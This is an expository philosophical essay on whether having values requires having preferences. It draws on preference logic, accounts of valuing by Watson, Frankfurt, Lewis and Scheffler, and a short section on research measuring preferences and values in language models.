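# Does having values require having preferences?

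## The argument that values require preferences

A preference is an attitude that ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee or peace above war. A person's values are the things that matter to them, such as honesty, friendship or fairness. The question of whether values require preferences comes up when someone claims to have values but no preferences, for example by saying, "I have no preferences, but I care about justice, compassion and love."

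An old objection to this is that a mind with no preferences would have no values either. Anyone who cares about justice would rather see a court free an innocent man than jail him, and anyone who cares about compassion would rather a passer-by stopped to help than walked on. "Would rather" is the everyday way of expressing a preference, so the speaker either has preferences or does not care about justice and compassion.

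The dispute belongs partly to ethics and partly to metaethics, which studies what value judgements are and how anyone could know that one is true. It also draws on the formal theory of preference, which logicians and economists developed for other purposes.

### The steps of the argument

Written out, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Having a value system involves caring how things go (the caring premise).
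2. Caring how things go is, or includes, preferring some states of the world to others (the preference premise).
3. So a mind without preferences has no value system.

A value system is the set of things a mind values, with whatever order or weight they have for it. A state of the world is a way things might be, described in as much detail as the comparison needs. The mind in the conclusion thinks and has beliefs but ranks nothing above anything else. This report calls it a "preferenceless mind".

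An objector may make the stronger claim that a mind without preferences could not even recognise values. This does not follow from the three lines above, which concern holding a value, meaning valuing the thing oneself. Recognising a value means knowing that the thing is valuable, and an antiques dealer can know that a chair is fine without caring for it. To reach the stronger claim, the objector needs a further premise, for instance that "better" is itself a notion about preference. Some philosophers hold a view of this kind. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an account on which X is better than Y if and only if rationality requires one to prefer X to Y. Even this account is not enough by itself, because a mind could know that rationality requires a preference without having that preference, just as a person can know that the law requires a tax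 return without filing one.

One case tests all of this. A mind can press a button that ends a famine in a distant country. Pressing it requires no sacrifice from anyone and has no side effects. The mind fully understands the situation, including how many people will starve if the famine continues, what starvation does to them, and that the button works. Yet it ranks neither outcome above the other. The objector thinks this mind obviously does not care about the starving, while the speaker has to maintain that it could. The case leaves open whether the mind presses the button, because the dispute is about the missing ranking rather than the mind's behavior.

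### What "constitutive" could mean

The argument depends mostly on the words "is, or includes" in the preference premise. Philosophers would say that preferences are constitutive of values, meaning they are part of what having a value is, rather than a cause, an effect or a sign of it. In practice, people conflate several ideas when they use the word "constitutive".

The objector only needs to claim that preference is a necessary part of valuing. He can accept that caring about the starving may also take attention, sorrow and a readiness to help, as long as he insists that these don't amount to caring without a preference that the starving be fed.

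A much stronger idea is that values are nothing but preferences. When a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked whether this was so, Taliaferro (2010) described two camps. Some philosophers take moral and aesthetic values to reflect correct preferences, so that it is proper to prefer compassion to cruelty. More sceptical philosophers think these values reflect only what individuals or communities happen to prefer. Both camps address what makes compassion valuable, not what it takes for a particular mind to value it. If ending the famine is good because it is correct to prefer it, then it is still good when the mind at the button doesn't prefer it, and that mind merely lacks an attitude it ought to have. The objector doesn't need the stronger idea, which would also make a liking for mint ice cream over pistachio count as a value.

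The weakest idea is that preferences are an effect or a sign of values. Fever is a common effect of infection and doctors rightly look for it, but some infections cause no fever. If preferences are related to values in the same way, it doesn't follow that values require preferences, however reliable the sign. Much of what makes the objection persuasive fits this weak idea just as well. When a man has no preference about whether his brother prospers or is ruined, his friends conclude that he doesn't love him. They may be right, and they may be reasoning from evidence, as a doctor does. The objector has to show that values without preferences are impossible, not just that nobody has met a case.

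### Preference, indifference and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". The evaluation is subjective because it belongs to an agent, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, and comparative because it concerns two things, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to one. "I love justice" therefore does not seem to express a preference. Anyone who argues that values require preferences has to explain how an attitude towards one thing involves a ranking of two.

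The usual notation uses the relation ≽, where A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Three attitudes to a pair of options can be defined from this relation as follows.

| Attitude | Symbol | Definition | At the famine button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | A ≻ B | A ≽ B, but not B ≽ A | The mind ranks the end of the famine above its continuing |
| Indifference | A ~ B | Both A ≽ B and B ≽ A | The mind ranks the two outcomes as equal |
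| Preferential gap | A ∥ B | Neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A | The mind does not rank the two outcomes at all |

Logicians usually take a few properties to be part of the meaning of "prefer" and "rank as equal". Nobody who prefers A to B also prefers B to A, nobody both prefers A to B and ranks them as equal, and everything ranks as equal to itself. Completeness is more contentious. An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them as equal. Economists commonly assume completeness, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often neither have nor need a complete ranking. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

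Logicians have also tried to define "good" using this notation, and their definitions seem to support the objector. On one definition, a thing is good when it ranks above its negation, so compassion is good when its presence ranks above its absence. On another, a thing is good when it ranks above something neutral, meaning something that ranks equally with its own negation. Both definitions require at least one thing to rank strictly above another. If they describe what it is for a mind to count something as good, then a mind without preferences counts nothing as good or bad.

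The definition can also go in the other direction, from goodness to ranking. Johan van Benthem proposed that x ranks above y when, of the two, x is good and y is not. By this definition, a mind that judged the end of the famine good and its continuation not good would prefer the end, even though the definition starts with the evaluation of single things, as the speaker seems to want. Her better reply is that the same logic covers impersonal betterness as well as people's wishes, so a definition of what is good need not describe what goes on in anyone who cares about it.

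### What the speaker may be denying

Before going further, the objector should find out what the speaker means by "preference", because the word has several meanings. Hausman (2012) lists four in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*. His dog prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense that it enjoys the beef more. Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another in the sense that she judged it superior. Racial preferences in hiring favour some applicants, but the people who apply the rule need not like those applicants better or think them superior. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad is asking which she chooses.

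A person who says she has no preferences is most likely thinking of enjoyment, or of cravings, which are desires that distress her when they are frustrated. She will eat whatever is on the table and doesn't fret when plans change. Some religious ideals of having no preferences may amount to this. Economists have a related notion of taste, which they contrast with values. Gravel et al. define a taste as a criterion for comparing states of affairs from the individual's self-interested viewpoint. Their example is Bob, who hires Anita instead of a legal babysitter because she is cheaper and doesn't complain when he and his wife come home two hours late. Someone could lose all such tastes and still rank a fed population above a starving one. In a talk at the London School of Economics, Hausman argued that it is a mistake to treat preferences as matters of taste beyond rational criticism, or to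 equate them with judgements of self-interest. If the speaker has given up only cravings and tastes, she still has preferences in the sense the argument uses, and she and the objector disagree only about what the word "preferences" means.

She could instead mean that she has no settled disposition to choose one thing over another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to any mental state, although economists have largely not followed him. People can prefer one outcome to another without being able to choose between them, as with which lottery ticket wins. They also choose without a preference when they have to do something and pick arbitrarily, a point Elliott Thornley stresses in his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*. The mind at the famine button must either press it or not, so a single press is weak evidence of a preference.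 Even reliable pressing could come from habit or obedience to a rule. On Samuelson's definition, however, reliable pressing is a preference, so a speaker who works steadily for justice has preferences even if she denies it.

The argument is interesting when "preference" means a mental ranking. Hausman's version needs one adjustment, because he lets "prefers" mean "judges to be better". If preferring were only that, it would be true by definition that any mind that judged it better for the famine to end also preferred that it end. Whether a mind could make the judgement and lack the preference ought to be an open question. It is safer to distinguish preference, which is an attitude, from value judgement, which is a judgement that something is good, bad, better or worse.

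Hausman also distinguishes partial rankings, which are based on one consideration, from total rankings, which are based on everything relevant. In his example, Thatcher might object to state health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening it on political ones. Someone torn in this way could have partial rankings without a total one. Pressing the famine button has no drawbacks so that only one consideration is relevant, and conflict between considerations therefore cannot explain a missing ranking.

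### How little the conclusion demands

A mind has preferences if it ranks even one state strictly above another. The objector does not claim that anyone with values must have complete, consistent or strong preferences. The speaker's claim is therefore extreme. She has to say that she ranks no state she could consider above any other, not even the famine's end above its continuing.

Decision theorists treat the assumption that a person has at least one preference as very weak. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, built a theory of rational choice on a short list of postulates, the fifth of which is that the person prefers at least one consequence to another. He thought this innocuous, because a context without such a preference would be "too trivial to merit study". Savage measures how probable a person thinks an event is by looking at which event she would stake a prize on. The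 proofs in Mayo-Wilson (2014), *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, use the fifth postulate to distinguish a certain event from an impossible one. If no prize is worth having, the method cannot tell the two apart, which is a limit on measuring belief by bets. Savage set this case aside because his theory had no use there, and he gave no argument that a mind without preferences would lack beliefs or values.

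A single preference for tea over coffee would not show that a mind cares about justice. If the preference premise is true, it should apply to each value separately, so caring about the starving would require a ranking that concerns the starving. This helps the objector, because even firm preferences about tea would then not be enough for the mind at the button to count as caring about the starving.

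### Three ways to have no preferences

A mind can lack preferences because it has compared every pair of outcomes, including the famine's end and its continuing, and ranks them as exactly equal. Such a mind still counts as rational by the standard axioms. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Thornley sets out, has four conditions for representing an agent as maximising expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Universal ties satisfy the first two directly. The other two constrain only agents who strictly prefer something, so they hold trivially. The mind maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number.

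Another mind compares nothing, so it has a gap between every two distinct things, including the two outcomes of the button. Reflection might or might not have led it to a ranking. One can attribute a gap between pyramids and pandas to the options themselves, which differ in ways that are hard to compare, but this explanation doesn't apply to the button, whose outcomes differ in a single, obvious respect.

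Or a mind may have no capacity to rank things by worth. It can still compare them in other ways, and it knows which of the two death tolls is larger. In the notation it looks the same as a mind that has the capacity but never uses it, because both have gaps everywhere, though the two minds differ in what they could come to do.

For ordinary agents, a standard test distinguishes a tie from a gap. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and is then offered A+, a slightly improved version of A that she prefers to A. If A and B were tied, she must also prefer A+ to B, since anything she prefers to A she also prefers to whatever is tied with A. If she still has no preference, A and B were not tied. Thornley's example of a tie is two pots of ten dollars each, where adding a dollar to one makes the agent prefer it. His example of a gap is a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album,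 where adding a dollar to the egg may well leave the agent still without a preference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to a hint in the 1954 edition of Savage's book and to a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to value itself, using a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Some philosophers reject the diagnosis in such cases. They think that either one career is better or the two are equal, but that it is indeterminate which.

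The test fails for a simpler reason when a mind has no preferences. Its first step requires an option A+ that the mind prefers to A, and this mind prefers nothing to A. An observer might still add a good harvest the following year to the outcome in which the famine ends, but that is an improvement only by the observer's standards. A mind for which everything is tied ranks the sweetened outcome level with both the original and the famine, while a mind that compares nothing does not rank it at all. Either mind truthfully answers "no" when asked whether it prefers the sweetened outcome to the famine. An observer who scored that answer in the usual way would report a gap in both cases, and would be wrong about the mind with universal ties. About all the observer can do is ask the mind whether it finds the two outcomes equal or makes no comparison, and trust that it knows.

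The difference matters to the speaker even if no outsider can detect it. "Indifferent" is an ordinary word for not caring, and a mind that ranks mass starvation and its end as exactly equal seems clearly not to care. She would do better to claim a gap, which means having made no judgment about whether the deaths make a difference. Whether a mind with such a gap can still care depends on what caring is.

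## What it is to value something

Philosophers who write about valuing mostly try to distinguish it from wanting. People want some things they think are worthless, whereas what they value shows what matters to them. The main accounts differ on whether valuing is a desire, a belief, an emotion or some mixture of these. Philosophers usually developed these accounts for another purpose, such as explaining free will, so it takes some work to see which ones entail that valuing requires a preference.

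### Values as rankings of worth

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) wanted to explain how people can act intentionally but unfreely, as addicts may. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on the injury, so he doesn't count his urge as a reason to hit the man, even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

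Watson's account supports much of the objector's case. In his view, a person's values and factual beliefs together produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered, and any being that makes such judgements must rank alternative states of affairs by their worth. He also points out that "what one most wants" can mean either what one desires most strongly or what one ranks highest, and like the objector, he uses "preference" for the second.

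However, Watson requires ranking only for free agency, which involves deciding what to do on balance. He doesn't show that each value contains a ranking of its own, and he allows that a person may have irresolvable conflicts and matters on which she doesn't know what to say. His account therefore allows a free agent to have some gaps in her ranking, but not gaps everywhere. A mind that thought some things worthwhile but never reached a verdict about what to do would not be a free agent in his sense, but his account of agency doesn't rule out its having values. The ranking he describes is also a judgement of worth, so it amounts to a preference only if judging one thing to be worth more than another involves preferring it.

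### Desires about desires

Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This definition requires an account of valuing, and Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, report that for Lewis a person values a thing if and only if he desires to desire it. The squash player presumably doesn't desire to desire his opponent's injury, so on this account he doesn't value it.

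The definition mentions no ranking. A desire to desire something is a pro-attitude towards one thing, having that desire. If wanting a thing always includes preferring it to its absence, then the valuer prefers having the desire to lacking it, but this preference is about his own mind. Imagine an aid worker who has gone numb after years of famines. He no longer ranks the end of the latest famine above its continuing, but he badly wants to want it to end. By Lewis's definition, he values the end of the famine. This is a problem for the objector, who thinks that caring about the starving requires a ranking that concerns them. It doesn't help the speaker either, because the aid worker still has a preference about his own desires.

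Some readers will take the aid worker as a reason to doubt the definition. Watson retells an example of Harry Frankfurt's that gives another reason. A man is curious about addiction and wants to know what it is like to crave heroin, so he desires to desire the drug, possibly without wanting to take any. Taken literally, the definition implies that he values heroin. To exclude him, it would have to restrict why the person wants the desire.

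Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, also explains caring through desires about desires, but he adds a commitment over time. Someone may idly want to flick away a crumb, and be willing to act on the desire, without caring about the crumb. He wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. When he does care about something, he wants to go on wanting it, at least until he reaches the goal. He considers it a lapse to neglect the desire, and he tries to renew it if it fades. Philip Quinn's review of Frankfurt's book *The Reasons of Love* gives a similar example, in which Frankfurt wants an ice cream for the pleasure of eating it, which doesn't imply that the ice cream is important to him.

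On this account, caring involves a preference. "All the same to him" describes indifference between keeping the desire and losing it, and a person who cares is not indifferent. Frankfurt mentions preferences explicitly when he says that a person who identifies with a desire gives its satisfaction some position, however low, in the order of his preferences and priorities, while a person who rejects a desire gives it none. As an example of a rejected desire, he imagines suddenly wanting to kill his beloved son and says that the desire would give him no reason to do so, not even a weak one that stronger reasons override. A speaker who relied on this account would concede that her concern for justice has a place among her preferences.

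Watson objects that higher-order desires are just more desires. When two desires conflict, a third that favours one of them only adds to the competing desires, and the person may not care whether the third one prevails. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every higher level, but Watson thinks this stops the series arbitrarily. He believes people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires should prevail. If he is right, this helps the objector, because valuing the end of the famine would then come with a ranking that concerns the famine itself, which the aid worker's case lacked.

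### Belief, emotion and reasons

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing has several components. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out the four conditions from Scheffler's 2010 essay on the subject. To value X for its own sake, a person must have:

1. a belief that X is good or valuable or worthy;
2. a susceptibility to a range of emotions about X, which vary with the context;
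3. a disposition to experience those emotions as merited or appropriate;
4. a disposition, in the relevant contexts of deliberation, to treat certain considerations about X as reasons for action.

Someone who values going to the opera believes it is worthwhile. She may feel ecstatic at the finale of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, and she isn't embarrassed by either feeling. She also gives the opera some weight when she plans her week.

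None of the conditions mentions a comparison. The belief is about one thing, and the opera-goer can treat tonight's performance as a reason to buy a ticket without first comparing the evening with any other. If the account contains a hidden preference, it is most likely in the second condition, since she tends to be delighted when the opera goes ahead and disappointed when it doesn't.

Kubala argues that the first condition isn't necessary. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is worthless because athletes earn too much for the good they do, fans invent rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and spectators waste their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learning about the German players and discussing them with friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and disappointed when Germany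 loses, and he thinks these feelings are appropriate. He satisfies every condition except the belief. At first he doesn't notice that he values football. When somebody later points it out and asks whether following the sport is worthwhile, he still says no.

One could reply that Rafael values the tournament's excitement, which he does think worthwhile because it brings people together. Kubala suggests checking whether he keeps watching football after the tournament ends. Kubala also describes a viewer who loves a trashy television show and would be upset if the network cancelled it, but cannot name anything valuable about it. She admits that other shows would probably be more relaxing or more fun, but she wants this one. A defender of Scheffler might insist that she implicitly believes the show is valuable. Kubala sees no evidence for this belief apart from her emotions and motives, so even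 if she has it, they explain why anyone would attribute it to her.

The speaker can't rest her case on her belief that justice is good, even though that belief doesn't rank one thing above another, because belief isn't enough for valuing. The antiques dealer believes his chair is fine but doesn't care for it. If belief isn't necessary either, then valuing depends mostly on the emotions and the reasons for action, and in Kubala's own examples these come with obvious preferences. Rafael wants Germany to beat Spain, and the viewer wants her show to continue.

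Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet drop the other components and identify valuing with a kind of affective state. Their *Well-Being as Fitting Happiness* describes valuings as stable states that guide deliberation and dispose a person to a variety of emotions about the thing she values. In a paper on valuing, Rossi et al. hold that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it, and that there are as many ways of valuing as types of sentiment. This is the most promising account for the speaker. On their theory of emotion, fear of a dog presents the dog as fearsome but needn't present anything else as less fearsome. A sentiment that consisted only of a readiness for such responses would therefore involve no comparison.

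### Patterns and underlying states

All of these accounts leave open whether valuing is a pattern in how someone acts, thinks and feels, or a mental state that produces the pattern. Jahn and Beck illustrate the difference with Barak, a devoted partner to Abby who becomes seriously depressed after work, lost friendships and ill health wear him down. He no longer works through tensions with Abby, responds little to her good and bad news, and gives her needs no special weight, but he still sincerely says that he values their partnership. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, valuing consists of having enough of the characteristic dispositions, so Barak no longer values the partnership. On the layer-account, valuing is a mental state that represents the partnership as valuable. Barak may still have that state, and his sincere statement is evidence that he does.

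Both views make it harder to claim that preference is a necessary part of valuing. On the surface-account, valuing something requires having the dispositions to a sufficient degree, but not having all of them. If preference is just one of the dispositions, someone could lack it and still value the thing because she has enough of the others. A defender of the claim would have to argue that preference has a special place among them, for example because most of the others depend on it. On the layer-account, the dispositions are effects of valuing. If preference is one of these effects, it is related to valuing as a fever is to an infection, and the defender would have to show that the underlying state is itself a preference. Jahn and Beck don't decide between the two views. They expect the choice to depend partly on what people want the concept of valuing for, such as explaining behavior in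 terms of mental architecture or predicting how someone will act.

The depressed Barak, though, may well still prefer that he and Abby stay together and simply lack the energy to act on it, so he is not a clear example of valuing without preferring. To use him against the objector, we would have to add that he ranks staying together no higher than separating, which would make his statement that he values the partnership much harder to believe.

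### From being glad to preferring

If valuing involves emotions, the objector can try to derive a preference from them. Suppose someone is disposed to be glad on learning that the famine has ended and sorry on learning that it hasn't. Does she thereby prefer that it has ended?

A difference between how someone responds to p and how she would respond to its absence suggests a preference. A disposition to be glad at p is not enough, because a mother may be glad that her daughter has taken a job abroad and might have been just as glad if her daughter had stayed. Sorrow at the absence of p makes the difference plain, but it may not be essential. A commuter who doesn't mind standing, but is glad when a stranger offers him a seat, seems to prefer the seat. So someone who says that she welcomes justice but is never distressed by its absence may have a preference too.

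The objection to the inference is that someone can be glad about one outcome and sorry about another without comparing them. If the woman hears that the famine has ended, she is glad, and if she had heard that it was continuing, she would have been sorry, but each response is to a single piece of news. A dog may leap about when its owner comes home and whine when she leaves without ever considering the two events together. Ranking two outcomes seems to require a single attitude that covers both, and a mind could react to each in turn without having one.

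The best reply is that the response already includes the comparison. To be sorry that a friend didn't come to dinner, one has to think of the friend's coming as what is missing. Being sorry that the famine continues likewise involves the thought of its ending. The two outcomes aren't an arbitrary pair like pyramids and pandas, because one is just the absence of the other. "I love justice" names only one thing, but the objector can say that the second is the lack of justice and doesn't need to be named.

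Sorrow involves comparison more clearly than gladness does. A person can enjoy a sunny morning without comparing it to any other morning she might have had. But sorrow about how things are seems to depend on some idea of how they could have been. If valuing involves this kind of sorrow, it is at least partly comparative.

How strong the objection is depends on what preferences are, and Jahn and Beck's distinction applies to preferring as well as to valuing. If a preference is a pattern of dispositions, then someone who is reliably glad about p, sorry about not-p and ready to act accordingly has about everything that preferring p requires. If a preference is a mental state that represents p as ranking above not-p, then the pattern is only evidence of a preference. Two unconnected mechanisms could in principle produce the gladness and the sorrow in a mind that never represented one outcome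 as ranking above the other, and the dog's mind may be like that.

It is harder to believe this of a mind that understands both outcomes and satisfies Scheffler's third condition. Such a mind considers gladness the appropriate response if the famine ends, and sorrow if it continues. Someone might say, "I'm glad she lived, I would have been sorry if she had died, both feelings would have been right, and I don't prefer that she lived." Unless "prefer" means something like "crave", it is unclear what the last clause denies. A philosopher could insist that the ranking is a further state that might be missing, but would then have to explain what difference its absence makes.

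Mixed feelings are a more ordinary exception. A father may be glad for his daughter's sake if she emigrates and sorry for her sake if she doesn't, but for his own sake be sorry if she goes and glad if she stays. Each pair of feelings supports a ranking in only one respect, and the two rankings conflict, so we can't infer from them which outcome he prefers overall. The famine button case involves no such conflict.

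So the inference is reasonable when the emotional responses to p and to its absence differ, the person endorses them, no other consideration interferes, and she can think of both outcomes together. The mind at the button meets the last two conditions by stipulation, so if it values the end of the famine in Scheffler's way, it very probably prefers it. The speaker would have a better case with a sentiment that doesn't respond to how things turn out. But even admiration for a long-dead composer, whose achievement is already settled, normally responds to news about his work. It would be odd for someone who admired Bach to feel exactly the same whether she heard that a lost cantata had turned up or that the last copy had burned.

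| Account | What valuing a thing is | Preference it entails |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | Counting it among the ends and principles of a good, defensible life | Some ranking of states by worth, for any free agent; not shown for each value |
| Lewis | Desiring to desire it | At most, a preference for having the desire |
| Frankfurt | Wanting it and being committed to going on wanting it | That the desire persist; its satisfaction also gets a place among one's preferences |
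| Scheffler | Believing it good, with emotions one finds appropriate and a readiness to see reasons in it | A preference for its presence, if the inference from gladness holds |
| Rossi et al. | Having a sentiment towards it | The same, but only for sentiments that respond differently to its presence and absence |

### Preferences without values

Even if every value requires a preference, it doesn't follow that having preferences is enough to have values. In his best-known argument on this point, from a 1971 essay that Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982), Frankfurt describes two drug addicts with the same physical condition, neither of whom can resist the drug. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting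 desires but doesn't care which of them prevails.

Frankfurt counts all very young children, all non-human animals that have desires, and perhaps some adults as wantons. A wanton can reason about how to get what he wants, and he may delay acting on one desire because of another. The wanton addict can therefore have plenty of ordinary preferences, for instance for a cheap and reliable dealer over an expensive and unreliable one. If caring requires endorsing or rejecting one's own desires, he has these preferences but cares about nothing.

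Frankfurt thinks it would be misleading to call the wanton neutral between his two conflicting desires, because that would suggest he finds them equally acceptable. The wanton neither prefers one of them nor prefers to stay out of the conflict. In the terms used here, he has a preferential gap about his own desires, not a tie. Frankfurt attributes this to an incapacity for reflection or a mindless lack of interest in evaluating motives, and denies that the wanton has looked for a basis for preferring one desire and failed to find it.

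Frankfurt's wanton lacks a further preference, about which desire should move him. Frankfurt says in a footnote to the 1971 essay that these higher-order attitudes express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. So on his view, some preferences are too low-level to count as caring, and caring requires a higher-order preference as well. Watson objects that if a creature can also be a wanton about its second-order desires, adding more layers of preference will never be enough to produce a value.

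Watson's examples in *Free Agency* support the same conclusion. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. Watson also thinks that people can be estranged from lasting desires. One man chooses celibacy because he thinks it will be the most fulfilling life for him, but he counts giving up sex as a loss. Another believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in giving up sex. Both men have the desire, but only the first values what he desires. Similarly, someone raised to think that people should always avoid divorce may keep his aversion to it after he has stopped seeing any justification for staying married.

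These may not all be preferences in the relevant sense. The mother's urge is a desire, but she surely ranks her child's living above the child's drowning. The man with the aversion to divorce is a better case, because his attitude is steady and concerns two alternatives. But if preferring something means ranking it higher in worth, he may prefer divorce and merely feel bad about it. Watson's examples show that desires don't suffice for values. They show the same about preferences only if some preferences are independent of what the person thinks worthwhile, as a liking for one flavour of ice cream over another seems to be.

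In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen complained that economic theory gives each person a single preference ordering, which is supposed to describe his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Sen proposed that people also rank the orderings themselves, and he called this a meta-ranking. Two men might both rank beef above lentils, but one is content with this while the other thinks it would be morally better to prefer lentils. Their preferences about food are identical, so only the meta-ranking shows that the second man has a value that conflicts with his tastes.

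Sen's proposal explains how someone can have a value that his first-order preferences don't express. But it doesn't let the speaker avoid preferences altogether, because a meta-ranking also places one thing above another.

### Measuring values in language models

This dispute has practical importance for artificial intelligence researchers who want to know what values a system has, or how to give it human ones. Preferences are relatively easy to write down and measure, and some formal work defines values in terms of them. *Value Alignment* (Sierra et al., 2021) represents a value through preferences over states of the world, and assesses how well a norm fits the value by whether following the norm leads to more preferred states. This is close to adopting the objector's preference premise as a definition. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia et al., 2018) instead starts from a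 set of moral values and a society's partial preferences among them. Such an ordering can rank compassion against honesty, but it doesn't explain what it is to hold either value, and a mind with a single value would have nothing to order.

The most prominent attempt to measure preferences in language models is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025). Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes described in text and asked which they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, that would predict the choices. More capable models gave more coherent answers. They were less likely to choose in cycles, picking A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1 percent. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, the utilities fitted to OpenAI's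 GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in these models in a meaningful sense.

The measurements are evidence of structured preferences, but concluding that models have value systems requires assuming that coherent preferences about outcomes amount to values. Frankfurt's wanton could also have coherent preferences, and a ranking of ice cream flavours can be transitive. The results look like values mainly because of their subject matter, such as whose lives count for more. Pairwise choices don't show whether a model endorses these rankings or would resist losing them.

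The method also cannot distinguish a model that is indifferent between two outcomes from one that has not compared them. The model has to pick one, and if it always picks whichever comes first, averaging over the two orders gives an even split, which looks like indifference.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) criticises the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. One objection is that preferences leave out the rich content of values. Someone's choice of one act over another doesn't reveal whether she thought the chosen act kind, fair or merely polite. Another is that a utility function puts everything on a single scale, but some values may be incommensurable, in which case a person has no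 complete ranking for the function to represent. Neither objection implies that someone could have values and no preferences.

The *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025) shows how the same preferences can fit different values. It gave language models examples of a user's choices in which a moral value always went together with a superficial feature. For instance, the user chose options that avoided harm and used formal language over options that served justice and used informal language. The test then swapped the pairing and asked the model to predict whether the user would choose an option that served justice in formal language or one that avoided harm in informal language. A model that had learned that the user valued avoiding harm would predict the second.

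The nine models generalised from the value at an average rate of 0.30, and every model scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The models had mostly inferred instead that the user liked formal language. The benchmark tests what a model infers about somebody else's values, so it provides little evidence about whether the models have any of their own. Its "deep values" are also still rankings, because the only evidence that the user cares about avoiding harm is that she chooses it over justice.

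## Compassion and love

Most general accounts of valuing include a preference somewhere, but they could still be wrong about particular values. Compassion and love are a good test because they seem to fit the preference premise best. Most people would say both involve wanting things to go well for somebody. If someone can feel compassion for people, or love them, without preferring that they fare well, then the premise fails even for the values that seemed to support it most.

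When the speaker says she cares about compassion, she may mean only that she wants more of it in the world, which would already be a preference. Her more interesting claim is that she is compassionate and loving herself, yet ranks nothing above anything else.

### The parts of compassion

Someone who feels compassion for famine victims normally notices that they are suffering, judges the suffering serious, feels pain at it and wishes it to end. Any of these can occur without some of the others. A torturer notices his victim's suffering and knows it is serious, but wants it to continue. A visitor to a hospital ward may find the patients' suffering painful to watch but wish only to leave. The director of a relief fund may wish for a famine to end, and work hard to end it, long after he has stopped feeling much about it.

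In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest, a Levite and a Samaritan each see a wounded man by the road, but only the Samaritan stops to help. According to *Compassion and Commanded Love* (1994), the Greek verb for the Samaritan's reaction describes a sympathetic emotional response, which immediately leads him to act.

Compassion's wish for suffering to end matters most to the argument, because anyone who has it ranks the suffering's end above its continuing, though perhaps in only one respect. A judge can feel compassion for a man she is about to send to prison and wish for his sake that he could go home, yet prefer on balance that he serve his sentence. In the famine button case, nothing competes with the wish, so a mind that had it would prefer on balance that the famine end.

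### Whether the wish is essential

The philosopher Lawrence Blum (2010), in *Compassion*, describes compassion as an emotional attitude with an irreducible element of feeling. He groups it with pity, helpfulness and well-wishing because all involve a regard for the good of other people. Someone could hardly have a regard for a child's good without minding whether she eats. So although Blum emphasises feeling, his account seems to require a wish for the other person's good as well.

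Psychologists often mention the wish explicitly. Goetz and colleagues, in a paper also called *Compassion*, define it as the feeling that arises in witnessing another's suffering and "motivates a subsequent desire to help". This makes the desire an effect of compassion rather than a part of it, but a feeling must still tend to produce the desire to meet the definition. Similarly, arsenic in a locked cupboard is a poison because of what it would do if someone swallowed it. A feeling could therefore count as compassion on an occasion when no desire followed, perhaps because the witness learned a moment later that the victim was an actor. A mind without preferences could meet this definition only if something always blocked the desire.

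Other definitions leave out the wish. *The Moral Value of Compassion* (2018), on the blog A Philosopher's Take, defines compassion as sharing another person's unpleasant feelings as a result of imagining their suffering. Goetz and colleagues would call this empathy, which they distinguish from compassion. An example in Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) suggests they are right to. Someone who empathises with a deeply depressed woman imagines how things feel to her, including how worthless she feels, whereas someone who sympathises with her sees her from the viewpoint of a person who cares about her, from which she and her welfare seem important. A perfect empathiser might share her feeling that she isn't worth helping, which is nearly the opposite of compassion.

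Sharing someone's pain may also produce the wrong preference. The hospital visitor would rather not feel as he does, and he can get relief by going home. His preference is about his own state, and satisfying it would not help the patients.

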